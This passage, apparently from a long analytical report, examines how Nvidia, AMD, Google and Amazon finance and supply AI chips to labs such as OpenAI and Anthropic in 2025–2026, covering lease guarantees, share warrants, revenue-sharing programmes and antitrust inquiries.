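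The guarantee is also smaller than the companies had considered. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026) reports that in July the companies were discussing a guarantee of up to $250 billion and a further $350 billion to finance OpenAI's chip purchases. Nvidia's August announcement included no chip financing. The guarantee covers the land, power supply and buildings, but chips are by far the largest expense in such projects. Nvidia has estimated that each gigawatt costs $50 billion to $60 billion in total, or $213 billion to $255 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

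Critics call this kind of deal circular financing because Nvidia supports a customer that then spends the money on Nvidia's chips. Huang's reply, quoted by the newsletter The State of AI, was "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." That is true as long as OpenAI can pay, and the guarantee is valuable because lenders are not sure it can. A lab without a similar backer would have to pay more to borrow or build less.

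The Ohio promise is exclusive purchasing limited to one site, so OpenAI can still use other chips elsewhere. It shuts rival chip designers out of a campus whose first phase would use more than twice as much power as all of OpenAI's chips did in December 2025. Hong reports that Nvidia is the exclusive supplier only for the initial phase, while Nvidia's announcement applies the exclusivity to the campus without that limit. The first 800 megawatts should become available in 2028, and the lease is long enough to cover several generations of chips, so the difference could matter a great deal in the 2030s.

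### Stakes in competing labs

By July 2026 Nvidia's share portfolio was worth nearly $100 billion, according to *AI: Nvidia's $170 Billion Neocloud Safety Net* (Parekh, 2026). It included shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia has also invested in xAI, in neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Nebius, and in Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

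Jing, who worked on the Federal Trade Commission's study of AI partnerships, argues that these stakes could lead Nvidia to favour the labs it part-owns. She also says that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to do so. The second claim seems too strong, because company directors have wide discretion over strategy and favouring one customer could easily cost Nvidia more than it gained.

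Nvidia's stake in OpenAI may give it only a weak motive to refuse chips to OpenAI's rivals. Its $30 billion investment buys about 3.5% of the company at the funding round's final valuation of $852 billion. In the earlier example of a chip shortage, a supplier needed to own just over 3% of the favoured lab to gain anything by refusing its rival, and a small risk of losing later orders was enough to wipe out the gain. Nvidia also owns part of Anthropic, and moving business from Anthropic to OpenAI would reduce the value of that stake. Labs in which Nvidia has no stake have more reason to worry about being refused chips.

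There is no public evidence that Nvidia has given a lab it part-owns earlier deliveries, more chips or lower prices than it gave a comparable rival. Jing found none, and the reports on Nvidia's 2026 financing deals don't mention any. This is weak reassurance, because any evidence would be in order records and delivery dates that Nvidia keeps private.

Nvidia has openly given OpenAI, which it partly owns, exceptional help with financing. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* adds up Nvidia's support for companies that buy or host its chips. Parekh's summary divides the total into as much as $164.5 billion of guarantees and other commitments and more than $7 billion of direct investment in AI clouds. The $164.5 billion probably includes the Ohio guarantee, which Nvidia disclosed in its report for the same quarter. If so, almost two-thirds of the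 guarantees and other commitments support one campus for OpenAI.

This means that a lab's access to Nvidia's chips can depend on Nvidia's willingness to back the lab's leases. It does not prove that Nvidia treated OpenAI unfairly. OpenAI wanted a very large site and agreed to fill it with Nvidia's equipment, and another lab might have received similar terms for a similar promise. In November, Kress, then interim chief executive after Huang's departure, said that Nvidia was taking a "very strong look" at which types of companies to help. She had reportedly resisted some of Huang's larger deals. Huang returned on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), so this more cautious approach may not last.

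### The AI Compute Partnership

In July 2026, Nvidia introduced a financing programme for smaller cloud companies, later known as the AI Compute Partnership. These companies often cannot borrow enough to buy chips, even when customers have signed long contracts to rent them. Nvidia had already used part of this approach in September 2025, when it agreed to support $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's capacity. Under the new programme, Nvidia also receives a share of the cloud company's revenue.

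The arrangement has three steps:

1. The cloud company buys Nvidia's chips at the normal price.
2. If it cannot rent out enough of the capacity, Nvidia rents some of it. Fortune (2026) reports Kress's explanation that Nvidia guarantees payment for a minimum portion of a data centre.
3. If the capacity earns more than an agreed amount, Nvidia takes part of the excess.

Suppose a data centre costs $100 million a year to finance and run. Nvidia guarantees $80 million of income and takes half of any revenue above $100 million. If customers pay only $60 million, Nvidia rents $20 million worth of unused capacity. If they pay $140 million, Nvidia receives $20 million on top of what it earned from selling the chips. Lenders care mostly about bad years, so the guarantee makes them more willing to lend.

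The numbers in this example are illustrative, and sources conflict on the real ones. Some trade press reports say Nvidia takes 50% of rental revenue above a cost threshold, but The Next Web's *Nvidia has paused parts of the revenue-sharing programme it launched in July* (2026) says the percentages have never been disclosed. Nvidia's launch announcement gives no figure, and EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026) confirms only that there is a threshold. The 50% figure may be accurate for some contracts, but Nvidia does not seem to have published it as a general term.

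Nvidia had made about $36 billion of commitments under the programme by late August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. The first two partners were Sharon AI, an Australian company that planned to install up to 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Firmus, which was building a campus for up to 170,000 GPUs in Batam, Indonesia. Sharon AI said its agreement lasts six years.

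Kress considers the risk limited because Nvidia could use the chips for other business if a partner's plans changed. Reusing the chips works if one cloud company fails while demand for compute stays strong. If demand falls everywhere, many partners will call on their guarantees at once, and Nvidia will have few other customers for the chips. Investors were already nervous in October, when several neoclouds' share prices fell by 15–20% in a week. That month Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, whose attempt to sell shares to the public had failed (Dina, 2026, *Huang: neocloud demand is 'off the charts'*).

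On 27 August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia had paused some deals under the programme. According to Sophia's summary of the report for Reuters, some Nvidia employees had told current and potential customers that the programme could draw antitrust scrutiny. They were concerned about how far Nvidia could dictate its customers' business. Nvidia had told some cloud companies that they could rent the chips only to customers it approved, and had signalled that it preferred several smaller AI firms to one large customer. Some potential partners objected to this control.

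Nvidia replied that the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". This does not contradict the *Journal*'s report, since Nvidia could pause some deals while continuing the programme, though Tom's Hardware calls the statement a denial. In September, Nvidia (2026) still named Sharon AI and Firmus among its partners for a large expansion of data centres in Australia, but their original agreements may have changed. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the paused deals.

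### A restriction that spreads compute

Nvidia's reported preference for several tenants would have spread compute among more companies, at least within the data centres it supported, whereas people usually worry that restrictive contracts will concentrate it in a few. Without that condition, one large lab could have rented all of Sharon AI's or Firmus's capacity. By insisting on several tenants, Nvidia would have reserved some chips for companies that a cloud might otherwise have ignored.

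If all 210,000 chips planned by Sharon AI and Firmus were GB300s, they would amount to roughly 525,000 H100-equivalents, because a GB300 has about 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five large labs, used about 620,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025. A single tenant could have come close to that by renting all the planned chips. Ten equal tenants would have about 53,000 H100-equivalents each, enough to adapt existing models and serve them to customers but far too little to match a frontier lab. The restriction could therefore help many small AI companies while making it harder for any of them to become a sixth large lab. It would also stop an existing large lab from taking the whole supply.

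Nvidia had legitimate reasons to care who the tenants were. It would have to pay if they left, so it needed to know whether they could afford the rent. Having several tenants also limits the loss if one fails. But a large lab with a long contract may be a safer tenant than ten start-ups, so credit risk does not fully explain the preference.

Spreading compute among more companies also protects Nvidia's bargaining position against the hyperscalers, some of which design their own chips. Hyperscalers accounted for $49 billion of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, according to Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*. Kress, the CFO, expected other customers to contribute about half of data-centre revenue. Small AI companies cannot afford to design chips, and none is large enough to support a new chip designer on its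 own. The more of the market they make up, the harder it is for a competitor to establish itself by winning one big customer.

The small companies and Nvidia could benefit from this. The cloud company might not, because it would lose the right to choose its tenants and might have to give up a large contract that is easier to finance. The large labs would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

The effect of Nvidia's guarantees also depends on whether Nvidia is short of chips or its customers are short of data centres. If chips are the limit, a guarantee for one cloud provider mostly moves chips away from another buyer. If data centres are the limit, a guarantee lets someone build a site that would not otherwise exist, and total compute grows. Nvidia's support for land and power in Ohio suggests that data centres are at least part of the limit, so the programme may have increased the supply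 of compute as well as changing who received it.

The legal risk is hard to judge. Section 1 of the Sherman Act could cover a limit on whom a cloud may serve. Section 3 of the Clayton Act would not, because such a limit is not a promise to avoid competitors' chips. Since *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), American courts have generally judged a supplier's limits on where or to whom a customer may resell by their effects on the market. Nvidia could argue that it was helping small companies compete. That defence would be much weaker if Nvidia had refused to approve tenants because they also used another designer's chips, but there are no reports that it did.

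Nvidia can influence the market without any such condition. In August it arranged for six large financial companies to seek $500 billion for AI infrastructure, and Huang said Nvidia might support up to 25% of a single project. Felix Wang, an analyst at Hedgeye Risk Management, told Brush and colleagues that the financing made Nvidia's products cheaper "without really cutting GPU prices". The financing can also work as a selective discount. If two cloud providers pay the same price for a chip, the one with Nvidia's support can borrow at a lower rate and rent out the chip for less.

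### Groq and Hugging Face

The US Justice Department is examining two deals that could reduce customers' alternatives to Nvidia. In December 2025, Nvidia paid $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a start-up that designs chips for running AI models. It also hired several Groq executives, including the founder, Jonathan Ross. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) reports that officials want to know whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust rules, and have formally asked it for documents.

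Companies generally have to notify the US government before a large acquisition and wait while officials review it, but buying a non-exclusive licence and hiring staff usually does not trigger that duty. Groq still operates independently, according to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*, and in principle it can license the same technology to others. But a chip company that has lost its founder and other senior staff may struggle to design its next chip.

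Nvidia's internal documents could show whether it paid so much mainly to use Groq's technology in new products, which might give customers better chips, or to stop a competitor from growing. Even if Nvidia wanted to stop Groq, the effect on who can train frontier models would be indirect. Groq's chips compete for inference, so a weaker Groq could leave labs paying more to serve their customers, with less revenue left to fund training. Kitson reports that Nvidia could face fines but that the government is unlikely to undo the deal. Nvidia defended the deal as an example of an economic system that rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers.

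The second inquiry concerns Hugging Face, which runs the best-known website for sharing open AI models. Nvidia agreed to buy the company in September 2026 for $12.9 billion. The Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* adds that officials have asked how the deal could affect Nvidia's competitors.

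Hugging Face's software helps developers run models on several companies' chips. If Nvidia let support for other chips fall behind, developers would need to do more work to switch from Nvidia's chips, even to cheaper ones. This would hurt small developers most, because frontier labs employ engineers who can write software for new chips and do not depend on Hugging Face to distribute their best models. The inquiry could therefore reveal a barrier for new chip designers and smaller AI companies without showing that Nvidia can stop an established lab from building frontier AI.

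Neither inquiry is mainly about how Nvidia allocates its chips. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is also continuing a years-long antitrust investigation into Nvidia's broader practices. That investigation is more likely to cover the order records and delivery dates needed to test whether Nvidia treats customers equally. The department had not announced any findings by early December 2026.

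## AMD's share warrants for OpenAI

In October 2025, a few weeks after Nvidia announced its plan to invest in OpenAI, AMD offered OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each if it bought enough of AMD's chips. AMD (2026) reported about 1.63 billion shares outstanding in January 2026, so the offer covers almost 10% of the company.

AMD's offer would make OpenAI a part-owner of its chip supplier, the reverse of Nvidia's investments in the labs it supplies. AMD needed a famous customer more than Nvidia did. The Decoder's *AMD signs a long term deal to supply OpenAI* describes years of trouble with AMD's software and networking, and OpenAI had never used AMD's hardware on a large scale.

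### How OpenAI earns the shares

AMD issued OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, together with an agreement to supply it with 6 gigawatts of Instinct accelerators. That is more than three times the power of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. According to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy only the first gigawatt.

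The shares vest in instalments, called tranches, as OpenAI and AMD meet several conditions.

| Condition | What AMD disclosed | What AMD withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | The first tranche vests after delivery of 1 gigawatt of MI450 chips. All 160 million shares vest only if purchases reach 6 gigawatts. | The number and size of the tranches |
| AMD's share price | The targets rise to $600 for the final tranche. | The earlier targets |
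| Technical and commercial conditions | OpenAI must meet them before it can use vested warrants. | What the conditions are |
| Deadline | 5 October 2030 | Nothing |

Chips that other companies buy for OpenAI also count towards the total, so a cloud company might pay AMD for a data centre's accelerators while OpenAI receives the shares. OpenAI loses any unvested shares at the deadline, or earlier if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI has broken it. The deadline gives OpenAI a reason to buy AMD's chips sooner than it otherwise might.

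### The effective discount

In AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), the two companies agreed to treat the warrant for tax purposes as a "sales discount or allowance". The size of the discount is the value of the vested shares divided by what OpenAI and its partners spend on chips. Nobody outside the two companies can calculate it exactly, because the vesting schedule and the chip prices are secret, but a rough example is possible with these assumptions:

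- Six gigawatts of chips cost $100 billion. Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal* (2026) gives this as the upper value of a later AMD deal of the same size.
- There are six equal tranches, one for each gigawatt.
- At a share price of $467, every tranche except the last has met its price target.
- OpenAI buys all 6 gigawatts and meets the other conditions.

The lower price is close to AMD's closing price of $466.84 on 2 November 2026, which EconoTimes reported in *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The higher price is the target for the final tranche.

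| | AMD shares at $467 | AMD shares at $600 |
|---|---|---|
| Vested shares | 133 million | 160 million |
| Value of those shares | $62 billion | $96 billion |
| Spending on chips | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Effective discount | 62% | 96% |

If the chips cost $150 billion instead, the discounts fall to about 41% and 64%. The discount at a share price of $467 would also be smaller if more of the tranches had targets above that price.

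AMD probably did not expect to give away so much. Its shares traded at about $165 before the announcement, according to TechCrunch's *Wall Street analysts explain how AMD's own stock will pay*. At that price, all 160 million shares would have been worth $26 billion, or 26% of the assumed spending. Most of the discount in the example comes from the rise in AMD's share price since then, and a fall could erase much of it.

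OpenAI also needs the money for the chips before it gets the shares. It can then sell the shares to pay for the next gigawatt. A price cut would have reduced AMD's cash income, but the warrant reduces the other shareholders' ownership. They may still be better off, since giving up nearly a tenth of the company is a small loss if the deal helps the rest nearly triple in value. It is impossible to know how much of the rise came from the OpenAI deal.

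### Compared with a loyalty rebate

Like the loyalty rebates in the Intel case, AMD's warrant rewards a customer for buying more without forbidding it to buy elsewhere. AMD described the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement and an incentive to make substantial purchases.

The effect is strongest near a threshold. Suppose OpenAI has bought 5 gigawatts from AMD and is choosing a supplier for the next one, for which AMD charges about $16.7 billion in the example. If AMD's shares are at $600, the purchase also unlocks shares worth $16 billion, so OpenAI's net cost is only about $700 million. Nvidia could hardly match that by cutting its prices. If AMD's shares are at $467, the sixth gigawatt unlocks nothing unless the share price later reaches the target, so OpenAI has much less reason to prefer AMD.

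The warrant is less restrictive than Intel's rebates in two ways. OpenAI keeps the shares it has earned if it later turns to another supplier, while a computer maker that missed Intel's target could lose its discount on the whole order. The thresholds are also fixed amounts of power rather than percentages of OpenAI's needs.

AMD is also a much smaller supplier than Nvidia, so it would be difficult to show that the warrant closed the market to a competitor. The supply agreement is not public and could contain stricter promises than the warrant. But OpenAI's later commitments to Nvidia suggest that it did not promise to buy only from AMD.

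### Meta and Anthropic

AMD made almost the same offer to Meta four months later. According to AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Meta can also earn up to 160 million shares at one cent each by buying 6 gigawatts of chips, and the final share-price target is again $600. Meta has made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, and its warrant expires in February 2031.

In a July 2026 deal, AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of MI450 chips and invest up to $5 billion in the company, according to James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*. The first gigawatt is due in the first half of 2027. AMD gets a stake in Anthropic in return, so the investment is not a discount in the way the warrants are. At the chip prices assumed above, the full $5 billion would cover about 15% of the cost of Anthropic's 2 gigawatts of chips.

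| Buyer | Date | Planned capacity | What AMD offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 gigawatts | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Meta | February 2026 | 6 gigawatts | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | 2 gigawatts | Investment of up to $5 billion in Anthropic |

OpenAI's advantage over these two competitors is therefore smaller than its warrant alone suggests. The two warrants together cover about 20% of AMD's outstanding shares, so AMD cannot make the same offer to every new customer.

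### A stronger competitor to Nvidia

The case for the deal is that it helped AMD reach the scale a chip designer needs to compete. OpenAI's engineers can also find faults that a small customer would miss. AMD's strategy chief, Mat Hein, called OpenAI a "pioneer" with "a lot of influence over the broader ecosystem", as quoted in Parameter's *AMD stock OpenAI partnership sends shares up*.

Other large customers followed. By November 2026, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle all had their first Helios racks running, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). AMD's Helios system links its newest accelerators in a single rack. AMD (2026) said smaller cloud companies, including Cirrascale and Vultr, were also installing it. This is consistent with OpenAI having made AMD a safer choice, but Meta had been buying from AMD under an agreement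 from 2023 and still got its own warrant. Buyers who could not get enough Nvidia chips might have turned to AMD anyway.

The benefit to other labs may be clearest in software, where better tools make it easier to switch from Nvidia. *AMD is investing $5 billion in Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models will help develop ROCm, AMD's software for running AI on its chips. Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026) reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said on the company's November earnings call that one Anthropic engineer had used Claude to get the lab's latest model running on AMD hardware in a weekend. Su's account is an anecdote from a company selling chips, but much of ROCm is open source, so small labs can use improvements that a large one paid for.

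OpenAI also has an unusual reason to welcome AMD's sales to its competitors. The last tranche of its warrants is worth nothing until AMD's share price reaches $600, and orders from Meta and Anthropic help raise that price. A lab with an exclusive supply contract would instead want its supplier not to sell to competitors.

The deal may not have increased the total supply of accelerators. AMD shares its foundry and memory suppliers with Nvidia. Eastmoney reports that demand for AMD's products exceeds supply, and that wafers, HBM and packaging limit its output. While those limits last, some of the chips AMD makes for OpenAI may replace chips Nvidia would have made for someone else. Labs would then gain a second supplier to bargain with, but not necessarily more compute. In the longer run, a second large designer gives TSMC and the memory makers another reason to expand.

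### Early claims on limited output

The case against the deal is that it gives the largest labs cheaper chips and earlier access to them. A newcomer that wants 100 megawatts cannot earn a warrant that starts to vest at 1 gigawatt, so it pays AMD's ordinary price and competes with labs whose chips may cost them less than half as much. *OpenAI's latest multi billion dollar chip deal* reports that OpenAI originally planned to use AMD's chips mostly to serve customers. Even if it does, the savings can pay for research and training on other hardware.

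The disclosed terms do not give OpenAI priority in delivery. A month after the deal, AMD said it had planned its supply so that several large customers could install systems at once, according to Statementdog's *超微半導體 (AMD) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025). Five companies received the first Helios racks at about the same time.

All five are very large companies, though, and their orders leave little of AMD's near-term supply for anyone else. Kovar puts AMD's planned deployments for 2027 at roughly 3 gigawatts, which matches the combined first gigawatts for OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Some of those chips arrived in 2026, and AMD may find more supply, but a lab that ordered in late 2026 would probably have to wait for a large delivery.

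The smaller clouds that buy AMD's chips may not help such a lab much. On 16 November 2026, TensorWave, a neocloud that specialises in AMD hardware, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of capacity for six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). TensorWave has only 35 megawatts installed today and expects to have more than 450 by early 2028, according to Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). OpenAI has therefore reserved about as much capacity as TensorWave plans to operate by then. The companies have not disclosed whether this capacity counts towards OpenAI's 6 gigawatts. If it does, OpenAI could receive AMD shares for chips that TensorWave bought.

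I think the deal has done more to strengthen an alternative to Nvidia than to shut out established labs, because two of OpenAI's main competitors got large AMD deals within ten months. The deal is worse for a possible sixth frontier lab. It gains from better AMD software, but three labs already ahead of it have claimed most of the hardware it would need.

### Deliveries by late 2026

AMD's new systems reached customers roughly on schedule. In July 2026 its Helios racks were in full production, with shipments due to start by the end of September (The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026)). In November Su said AMD had begun shipping the MI455X, the accelerator in those racks, in volume during the third quarter.

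AMD has not announced how much of the first gigawatt OpenAI has received, but its sales suggest that the total is well under a gigawatt. AMD's data-centre revenue from July to September was $8.5 billion, including ordinary server processors. At the assumed price of $16.7 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for only about half a gigawatt even if it had all come from accelerators for OpenAI. AMD expects about $17 billion of revenue from all its products in the final quarter. The first tranche of OpenAI's shares had therefore probably not vested by early December 2026, and OpenAI had not yet received the large discounts in the example.

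### Chips made mainly for one buyer

OpenAI is also developing its own accelerator. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom, a company that helps others turn chip designs into products, to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026 (Reuters). By November 2026 OpenAI had chosen AMD's server processors to run alongside the first of these chips, according to Kovar, so AMD will earn some money from systems that use a competitor to its own accelerators.

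OpenAI is the intended user of the whole 10 gigawatts, but the chip would not exist without OpenAI, so this differs from buying up a product that other labs were already using. A competitor could still lose out because the new chip needs manufacturing capacity and memory that other accelerators also use. It also needs engineers from Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs. The programme gives OpenAI more bargaining power too, because it can threaten to use its own chips if AMD or Nvidia asks too much.

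Cerebras is a smaller supplier whose accelerators, each the size of a dinner plate, generate answers unusually fast. In January 2026, OpenAI and Cerebras announced that OpenAI would take 750 megawatts of capacity in stages through 2028. That is an eighth of the capacity in the AMD agreement, but it could take up most of what Cerebras can build for years. Other labs that want very fast inference might have to wait or use slower chips, though they can still train frontier models on hardware from Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD.

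Such a large order helps Cerebras raise money and expand, but it also leaves the company dependent on OpenAI. Cerebras previously depended on G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company that provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024. If OpenAI's own chips eventually do the same job more cheaply, Cerebras will need other customers, who will be harder to win if it has spent several years turning them away.

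## Google and Amazon as chip suppliers to Anthropic and OpenAI

Nvidia and AMD make most of their money by selling hardware. Google and Amazon also design chips, but they run clouds, develop their own AI models and own shares in independent labs as well. Anthropic trains and runs Claude partly on Google's TPUs, and Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini models, so Google has more to gain than Nvidia from weakening Anthropic. Yet since October 2025, Google has promised Anthropic more compute than Anthropic had from all its suppliers at the time.

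### How a supplier could favour its own lab

When compute is scarce, Google serves itself before its cloud customers. Sundar Pichai, CEO of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in July 2026 that research on artificial general intelligence comes first, then core products such as Search and YouTube, then cloud customers, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *Google 開始銷售 TPU 晶片，正式跨足半導體供應商行列* (2026). Google was so short of capacity that it planned to rent some from other companies.

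Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). They could also use what they learn about Anthropic's business and compute needs to compete with it. A large order for chips two years ahead, for example, might reveal when a lab plans its next big training run.

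Google's stake in Anthropic only weakly protects Anthropic from Google withholding chips. Fortune (2026) puts the stake at roughly 14%. If Google withheld chips and Anthropic's profit fell by $1 billion, Google's share of the loss would be about $140 million. In a shortage, when Google could use the chips itself, withholding them would be profitable if Google earned more than about 14 cents of extra profit from Gemini for every dollar of profit Anthropic lost.

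Gemini might not gain much if Google limited Anthropic's access to its chips, because Anthropic has other suppliers and many of its customers could switch to OpenAI instead of Google. Google also needs the money. Alphabet spent $5.9 billion more than it brought in between April and June 2026, and it expects to invest about $200 billion this year. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year, roughly a sixth of Google Cloud's annual revenue at that quarter's pace. A large outside customer also helps Google spread the cost of designing each new TPU.

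Google and Amazon also earn money from Claude by selling it to their cloud customers, as Microsoft does, for a fee that Anthropic pays them. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales carry such fees, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon booked a $16.8 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in the first quarter of 2026. It has less reason than Google to withhold compute from a lab, because its Nova models are further from the frontier than Google's models.

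### Google's TPUs for Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic and Google announced a deal worth tens of billions of dollars that would give Anthropic access to up to one million TPUs. Google Cloud (2025) expected this to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. If all one million were TPUv7 chips, they would provide almost twice Anthropic's estimated compute in December 2025. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Anthropic’s Multi-Cloud AI Factory* describes the deal as Google reserving a large part of its future TPU capacity for an outside lab.

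In April, Anthropic (2026) announced a larger agreement with Google and Broadcom for several more gigawatts of TPU capacity starting in 2027. In return, Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 and pay any shortfall, according to Sean's (2026) report on its prospectus, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It has also agreed to take more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion.

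Some of Anthropic's TPUs will come through Broadcom, which helps Google produce them. Broadcom will lease equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary and accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that the normal interest rate is 9% a year, added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. The credit is expensive, but it lets Anthropic use the chips before earning the money to pay for them.

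Parekh calculates that about $400 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on TPUs. Google is therefore much more important to Anthropic than the cloud contract alone suggests.

Google also bought about $10 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), though Fortune had reported a further $30 billion. Google can delay some of the additional money if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which it has so far exceeded. Other conditions concern Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. The disclosed terms do not bar Anthropic from using other chips or Google from supplying other labs.

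### Amazon's Trainium for Anthropic

Amazon became Anthropic's main cloud provider before Google became a major supplier, and it had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by early 2026. By April 2026, Anthropic was training and serving Claude on more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, many of them at Project Rainier.

That month Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. Nearly 1 gigawatt was due by the end of 2026. The agreement covers Amazon's ordinary processors and its Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4 chips, with an option to buy later generations of Trainium. The prospectus lists the commitment as a minimum of $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036.

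Anthropic calls AWS its "primary training and cloud provider", which suggests partial exclusivity, but it has not disclosed any share of its work that must stay with Amazon. Google is the larger supplier by average minimum spending, at $16.5 billion a year compared with Amazon's $11 billion.

Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic under the new agreement and offered up to $20 billion more. The prospectus lists up to $15 billion, which Amazon will provide in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. This resembles Nvidia's original plan to invest in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. If Anthropic put its next gigawatt on TPUs instead of Trainium, it might have to wait longer for Amazon's money. This incentive to choose Trainium is probably weak, because Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Anthropic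 blacked out the capacity targets in the published contract, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding they are.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, credits some of Trainium's progress to work with Anthropic, which was also using Google's TPUs at the time. Amazon evidently found the work worthwhile without exclusivity.

### Three kinds of chip

Anthropic uses Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and it is adding AMD's GPUs. It manages them as a "single, fungible pool", according to the prospectus quoted by Rijo. Software that Anthropic spent years developing assigns each job to a suitable chip. Most of Anthropic's Nvidia capacity comes from cloud companies and a lease from SpaceX.

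This flexibility limits how much a supplier can charge. Suppose a lab spends $10 billion a year with one supplier, and moving the work to another kind of chip would cost $1 billion in engineering and delays. The supplier can raise its price by almost 10% for a year before the lab would save money by leaving. If the lab already has good software for the other chip, moving might cost only $100 million, and the limit falls to about 1%. Both figures assume another supplier has chips available at the old price.

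Keeping three chip options open creates extra work for engineers, who have to adapt each new model to chips with different strengths and programming tools, then check that it gives equally good answers on all of them. They do not always succeed. In September 2025, Anthropic explained that three faults had made some of Claude's answers worse. One was a configuration error on its TPU servers, and another involved a bug in the software that translates programs into instructions for TPUs.

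These costs may be falling. Lisa Su has described an engineer using Claude to get a model running on AMD's chips in a weekend, which suggests that AI can do much of the work. But making a model run cheaply for millions of users can take far longer than getting it to run at all.

Anthropic's contracts now limit its ability to switch suppliers more than its software does. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year, or about 87% of its annualized compute and infrastructure spending for July–September 2026. It owes this money even if it moves the work elsewhere, although it can cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

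If Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled again, that share would fall to about 22%, and Anthropic could offer the rest of its spending to any supplier with chips. If its spending stopped growing, Anthropic would have little left to bargain with.

### Amazon's agreement with OpenAI

Amazon made a similar deal with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, on 27 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion in it, with $15 billion up front and $35 billion after OpenAI met certain conditions, which the announcement does not name. OpenAI agreed to add $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion agreement with AWS. It will use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium3 and Trainium4 capacity, slightly more than the power capacity of OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

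AWS also became the only outside cloud that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for companies to build and manage teams of AI agents. OpenAI can still sell Frontier directly, and this exclusivity does not stop Amazon from selling compute to Anthropic.

| | Google and Anthropic | Amazon and Anthropic | Amazon and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Up to one million TPUs, then several more gigawatts from 2027 | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium |
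| Spending by the lab | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | $100 billion over eight years, plus an earlier $38 billion |
| 2026 investment in the lab | $10 billion, with up to $20 billion more | $5 billion, with up to $15 billion more | $15 billion, with up to $35 billion more |
| Disclosed exclusivity | None | None | Distribution of Frontier through outside clouds |

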